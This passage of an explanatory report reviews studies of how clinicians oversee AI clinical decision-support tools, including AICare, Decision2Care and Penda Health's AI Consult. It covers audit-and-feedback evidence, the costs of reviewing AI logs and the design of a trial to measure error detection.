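|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ask clinicians how much they trust the system | They may trust a bad system, or say one thing and do another |
| Trust that matches accuracy | Compare how often clinicians expect the system to be right with how often it is right | They may know the error rate without knowing which answers are wrong |
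| Detection of AI errors | Count how often clinicians reject wrong advice and how often they accept correct advice | A clinician who rejects everything catches every error |
| Better care | Compare patients' outcomes | Many patients would do equally well or badly whatever the system advised |

Stated trust is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because it may not match what users do. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which inexperienced users tended to follow wrong AI advice even when they said they were skeptical of it.

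To see how the second and third outcomes differ, suppose a system gives correct advice for 90 of 100 patients. One physician expects it to be right 90% of the time and always follows it. Her trust matches its accuracy exactly, but she catches none of its ten errors. A second physician accepts 86 of the 90 correct recommendations and three of the ten wrong ones. A simple measure of the difference between them is:

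discrimination = share of correct advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

The first physician scores zero (100% − 100%), and the second scores about 66 percentage points (96% − 30%). If the second physician also decides correctly whenever she rejects wrong advice, she makes the right decision for 93 patients, compared with 90 for the first. But a hospital that counted only how often physicians agreed with the system would rate the first one higher.

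### AICare: more confidence, about the same accuracy

Zhu and colleagues tested AICare, a program that predicts a patient's risk from records of successive visits. The 16 participants were nephrology clinicians, who assessed patients with advanced kidney disease, and obstetrics clinicians, who assessed the risk of premature birth. Each worked with and without the program, and the researchers varied the order. AICare showed a chart of the patient's risk over time, a list of the factors that influenced it most, a comparison with other patients and a written recommendation from a language model.

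Clinicians using AICare reported a lower mental workload (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), but their accuracy was about the same. The added confidence could be good or bad, depending on how confident they were before. For clinicians who are right 75% of the time, a rise in confidence from 65% to 75% would match their accuracy, while a rise from 75% to 85% would make them overconfident, and they may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. With only 16 clinicians, the study could have missed a modest change in accuracy in either direction.

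How clinicians used the display is more relevant to oversight. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively, tried to find fault with the program's reasoning, and tended to take slightly longer. Junior clinicians interacted with it less and used it mainly to organize their own analysis. In interviews, clinicians described building trust by checking the program's reasons against the patient's history. Disagreeing with the program did not necessarily reduce their trust, and it often led them to think again if the program's evidence was plausible.

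The AICare results suggest that experienced clinicians will use evidence about an AI recommendation if it is in front of them, and that the least experienced clinicians checked it least. However, AICare displayed its evidence before the clinician decided. Physicians who open a log the next morning can use it only for later decisions, and they may not have time to open it. A hospital could use inference records to build a display like AICare's, but physicians might not get the same benefit from the stored records themselves. Even a live display may not help much. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which lists of influential inputs often failed to improve decisions, because they added mental effort without helping users notice errors.

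### Decision2Care: a very detailed record

A more detailed log might make errors easier to find. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system designed with this in mind. A model answers set questions, such as which diagnosis is most likely or whether to order a particular test, by giving a probability for every option rather than writing out its reasoning. Fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions, such as ordering a test when the probability for ordering it reaches 0.5. The log stores each question, the patient information available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule applied.

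One patient had abdominal pain soon after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the system assigned a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, and 0.05 to the true diagnosis, a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan. A log of only the final answer would show a correct diagnosis. The full log also shows that the system first assigned a high probability to a disease of an organ the patient no longer had, which a physician would want to know before relying on the system early in an emergency.

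Reviewers can also test what the system relied on by removing a result and running the case again. When Bao and colleagues removed two blood tests, lipase and amylase, accuracy for patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports made no difference for those patients. This kind of test gives much better evidence than an explanation the system writes afterward.

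Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on 546 past emergency admissions in Boston. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, while a text-writing system achieved 86.1%, 89.9% or 91.7%, depending on the language model it used. A hospital could therefore have to choose between a clearer record and accuracy up to 5.2 percentage points higher. More than half of the gap between Decision2Care and the two better models came from cholecystitis cases, in which Decision2Care often recorded gallstones but missed the inflammation.

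The figures measure the system's accuracy, not whether a physician with the log would catch more of its mistakes. In four cases the system was confident but wrong, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. They already knew the recorded diagnosis, whereas a physician using the log on a ward would have to suspect the error first. The study used past admissions, so nobody treated a patient with the system's help. Bao and colleagues call for prospective trials.

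### What feedback from records does in general

Logs could also help clinicians who never open them, if someone else analyzes the records and reports the results to them. This is called audit and feedback, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than any other use of clinical records. Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical studies, covers 292 randomized trials in the 2026 version of its review *Audit and feedback*. In most of the trials, physicians received the feedback, usually about the drugs they prescribed or the tests they ordered.

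The median improvement from feedback was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from zero to 8.6. When Cochrane gave more weight to larger trials, the mean improvement was 6.2 points, with a plausible range of 4.1 to 8.2. If physicians follow a guideline for 60 of every 100 patients, feedback would typically raise that to between 63 and 66.

Older versions of the review found larger medians. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* gives a median of 7 points for the 2003 version. *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions* gives 4.3 points for a later version with 140 trials, in which a quarter of the interventions had no effect or a negative one. The decline may reflect better practice at the start of later trials rather than less effective feedback, since Cochrane found that feedback helps more where there is more room to improve.

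Cochrane associates larger effects with several features of the feedback:

- It concerns the individual clinician, not the team.
- It compares the clinician with the best performers or a set standard. Comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference.
- It comes with a local champion whom the clinician already knows.
- It includes discussion and a specific plan for improvement.

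Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Not all the trials tested repetition directly, so this could be because researchers repeated feedback mainly where practice was hard to change.

The evidence runs only to June 2020, before hospitals had language-model assistants. More importantly, most of these trials had a fairly clear target, such as prescribing fewer unnecessary antibiotics. Overseeing AI has no such target, because whether a physician should accept its advice depends on the case. Before a hospital can report that a physician accepted 12 wrong recommendations last month, someone has to determine which recommendations were wrong.

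### Penda Health: feedback on responses to AI

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave clinicians this kind of feedback about an AI tool called AI Consult. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. AI Consult uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit. A green result means no concern, yellow means optional advice, and red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge, although they can leave their decision unchanged.

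*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool's introduction in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians access. For the others, the tool ran the same checks in the background and logged the results without displaying them. Managers then tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was red.

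| Clinicians and period | AI Consult's results | Individual feedback | Visits left in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without access, at the start | Logged but not shown | No | 35–40% |
| With access, at the start | Logged and shown | No | 35–40% |
| Without access, later | Logged but not shown | No | About 40% |
| With access, later | Logged and shown | Yes, with coaching | 20% |

At first, displaying the warnings made little difference. The rate fell after Penda began telling clinicians their rates and how they ranked among their colleagues, which surprised many of them. But Penda also made the software faster, appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and publicly recognized those who used the tool well. The group without access rules out a general improvement across the clinics, but nobody can separate the effect of the feedback from the effects of these other changes.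 The least responsive clinicians improved at first and then slipped back.

As fewer visits were left in red, decisions also got somewhat better, according to independent physicians who read the notes without knowing which group a clinician was in. After the feedback began, clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. In the first month, the differences were only 6% and 4% and could have been due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, adds that unusually high error rates at the start and a nonstandard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the improvement.

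Penda's experience also shows how little reviewers can learn from a log about why clinicians disregard advice. Korom and colleagues note that clinicians with a high left-in-red rate might not have seen the alerts, might not have read them, or might have deliberately rejected them. Staff found one important cause by watching clinicians at work. The tool was often so slow that its advice came too late to use. Anyone who saw only the recorded rate would have thought those clinicians careless.

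### Whether clinicians caught the tool's errors

The left-in-red rate measures agreement with the AI, so it counts a correct rejection of a bad warning as a failure. Research on the tool's errors gives a better idea of oversight. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of the tool. They found harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians therefore kept out at most 48 of the 115 (42%). They may have already intended to do some of the 67, so the number the tool caused is uncertain.

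Penda's own staff had audited the same version earlier and found no harmful advice in 99 usable cases. If 7.8% of recommendations had been harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been 0.922⁹⁹, or about 0.03%, so luck can't plausibly explain the difference. The tool or the type of case may have changed between the two reviews, or the reviewers may have applied different standards. A hospital that reviews its own logs should have outside physicians check a sample, because its staff could be too lenient with a tool they helped to introduce.

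The later randomized trial looked at both errors and patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, compared 52 clinical officers who had the tool with 51 who did not, at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them:

| Panel's finding | Red alerts |
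|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |

Clinicians rejected 232 recommendations, but the panel considered only 42 unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 190 of the rejections concerned advice that the panel did not consider unsafe or inappropriate. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. For red alerts, the larger problem was therefore that clinicians used too little of the good advice. In the 2024 review, more than half of the harmful advice reached the notes, which suggests the opposite problem. A hospital needs to measure both, because a campaign to make clinicians follow alerts could solve the first problem but worsen the second.

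The trial did not find that the tool improved patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favor, but the plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. The panel rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool.

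The University of Birmingham announced these results under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The title fits the ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans, but someone who read only the title could easily assume that patients did better too. The announcement also includes a warning that the findings may not apply in richer countries, where care is already of a high standard.

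Both groups in the trial worked in clinics with regular audits and performance feedback, and the researchers added no incentives to follow the tool. The trial did not test feedback from logs, so it does not show whether the more intensive feedback of the earlier study would have improved outcomes.

### What changes when clinicians know someone is watching

Reviewing logs can change clinicians' behavior even before the review produces any findings, because they know that a colleague or manager may read the results. Physicians who fear liability may also defer to the AI more when its results stay in the patient's file, although the X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues gave only weak evidence of this.

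Logging by itself may have little effect. Penda logged the feedback AI Consult would have given to clinicians without access, and their left-in-red rate did not fall. This is weak evidence, because every group was logged and the clinicians may have ignored a record that nobody discussed with them. The rate fell only in the group where managers used the log to compare and coach clinicians.

How clinicians change their behavior probably depends on what the hospital counts. At the trial's rate of unsafe advice, about four of every 100 red alerts would be unsafe to follow. A clinician who followed all 100 would leave none in red, while one who followed 96 and correctly rejected the four unsafe ones would leave four in red and rank worse. Over time, clinicians ranked this way would learn to defer to the tool. A hospital can avoid this by having reviewers judge a sample of the rejections and removing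 the justified ones from the count.

Better notes can also improve ratings of care, even when the care itself has not changed. Penda's coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterward, so that the AI's advice would come in time. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the physicians who rated the care could judge only what the notes contained. Errors in history-taking fell by 32%, more than any other kind. Clinicians may have asked better questions, or they may have written down more of the answers to the same questions. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could have been due to chance.

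Better notes are valuable in themselves because the next clinician will rely on them. But a hospital that wants to know whether monitoring improved care should also use measures that don't depend on what clinicians write in their notes, such as laboratory results, return visits and calls to patients.

### The cost of review

Noori and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's view that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee every output of a generative AI system. Penda's clinics, for example, generated more than 8,000 model calls a day. Checking each call for one minute would take more than 133 hours, the work of about 17 people on eight-hour shifts. The 108 physicians who rated visits for Korom and colleagues completed 7,053 ratings in total, fewer than the calls the tool made in a single day.

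More detailed logs take longer to read. Decision2Care's model answered an average of 233 questions per case. A reviewer who spent two seconds on each would need almost eight minutes to review a diagnosis that the system reached in about two seconds.

Random sampling is feasible but finds few errors. If 4.2% of red alerts contain unsafe advice, as the panel found in the Penda trial, a reviewer would read about 24 alerts to find each unsafe one. At five minutes per alert, that is two hours of review for each unsafe alert. Reviewing only red alerts would also miss many errors. Korom and colleagues found treatment errors in 68.1% of the visits in which the treatment check ended red and in 33.6% of those in which it ended green.

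A confidence score could make review more efficient. Decision2Care gave its highest confidence to 269 admissions (49.3%) and was right in 98.5% of them, leaving about four errors in that group and roughly 70 in the other 277 admissions. Reviewers who read only the less confident half would have seen about 95% of the errors. They would have missed the four high-confidence errors, which physicians are probably also least likely to question. This approach depends on the score being informative. In Bern, BEACON's predicted risk was lowest for some patients who were about to deteriorate, so reviewers following the score would have been less likely to check them. Adding a small random sample of high-confidence cases to the review would help reveal this kind of fault.

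Hospitals may want to use a language model as the reviewer. Korom and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1. AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 22% according to GPT-4.1's ratings and by 13% according to the physicians' ratings. For diagnostic errors, the reductions were 19% and 16%. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the model that gave the advice, so its ratings may be biased toward the same kinds of answers. Hospitals could still use an automated reviewer to select cases for people to read, as long as people also read some cases it did not select.

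Reviewers may use their time most efficiently by improving the tool instead of individual clinicians' responses. In Bern, one analysis of the log led the hospital to withhold the first hour's alarms for every later patient. Reviewing each physician's response to those alarms would have taken much longer and left the alarms unchanged.

### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would keep the AI tool the same for everyone and vary only what clinicians can learn from its records. The hospital would log every run and response for all groups, so that researchers could measure them in the same way. It could then randomly assign wards or clinics to four groups:

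| Group | Access to the log | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only for incident reviews | None |
| 2 | Clinicians can open the records of their own patients | None |
| 3 | As in group 2 | A monthly report that only the clinician sees |
| 4 | As in group 2 | The same report, which the clinician's manager also sees |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of access, comparing groups 2 and 3 would show the effect of feedback, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would show the effect of clinicians knowing that a manager is watching. Clinicians in different groups would talk to each other, so assigning whole sites would be better than assigning individuals, as long as there are enough sites.

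The monthly report should count how often clinicians accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Physicians who don't know the patient's outcome or the clinician's group would judge a random sample of recommendations, including cases where the tool raised no concern. Researchers can't ethically insert wrong advice into real care, but they could add some simulated cases with known errors and compare how many errors each group catches. They should also ask clinicians how often they expect the tool to be right and compare the answers with its measured accuracy.

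The necessary size depends on the outcome. For a comparison of two groups with the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. Patients of the same clinician tend to resemble each other, so the Penda trial planned for 1.5 times as many patients as a calculation ignoring this similarity would require. The table uses the same multiplier.

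| Outcome | Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians reject harmful advice | From 42% to 60% | About 175 harmful recommendations |
| Treatment fails | From 2.0% to 1.5% | About 16,000 patients |
| Treatment fails | From 2.0% to 1.8% | About 110,000 patients |

If 7.8% of recommendations are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 2,250 records in each group to find 175. That is a large workload, but the Penda researchers have already done a similar amount of review. The Penda trial had about 4,700 patients in each group and could reliably detect a drop in treatment failures only if it was about half or more. A trial with realistic funding should therefore use error detection as its main outcome and follow patients mainly to check for harm. Several hospitals could later combine their results to look for a difference in patient outcomes.

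Researchers should also record how often clinicians open the log, how long they spend on it and how many hours the reviewers work. If physicians in group 2 rarely open the log, a lack of benefit would be stronger evidence that they lack time than that the log's contents are unhelpful. The trial should continue for several months after the reports stop, to find out whether clinicians still catch the errors they learned to recognize or the hospital has to keep paying for the reviews.
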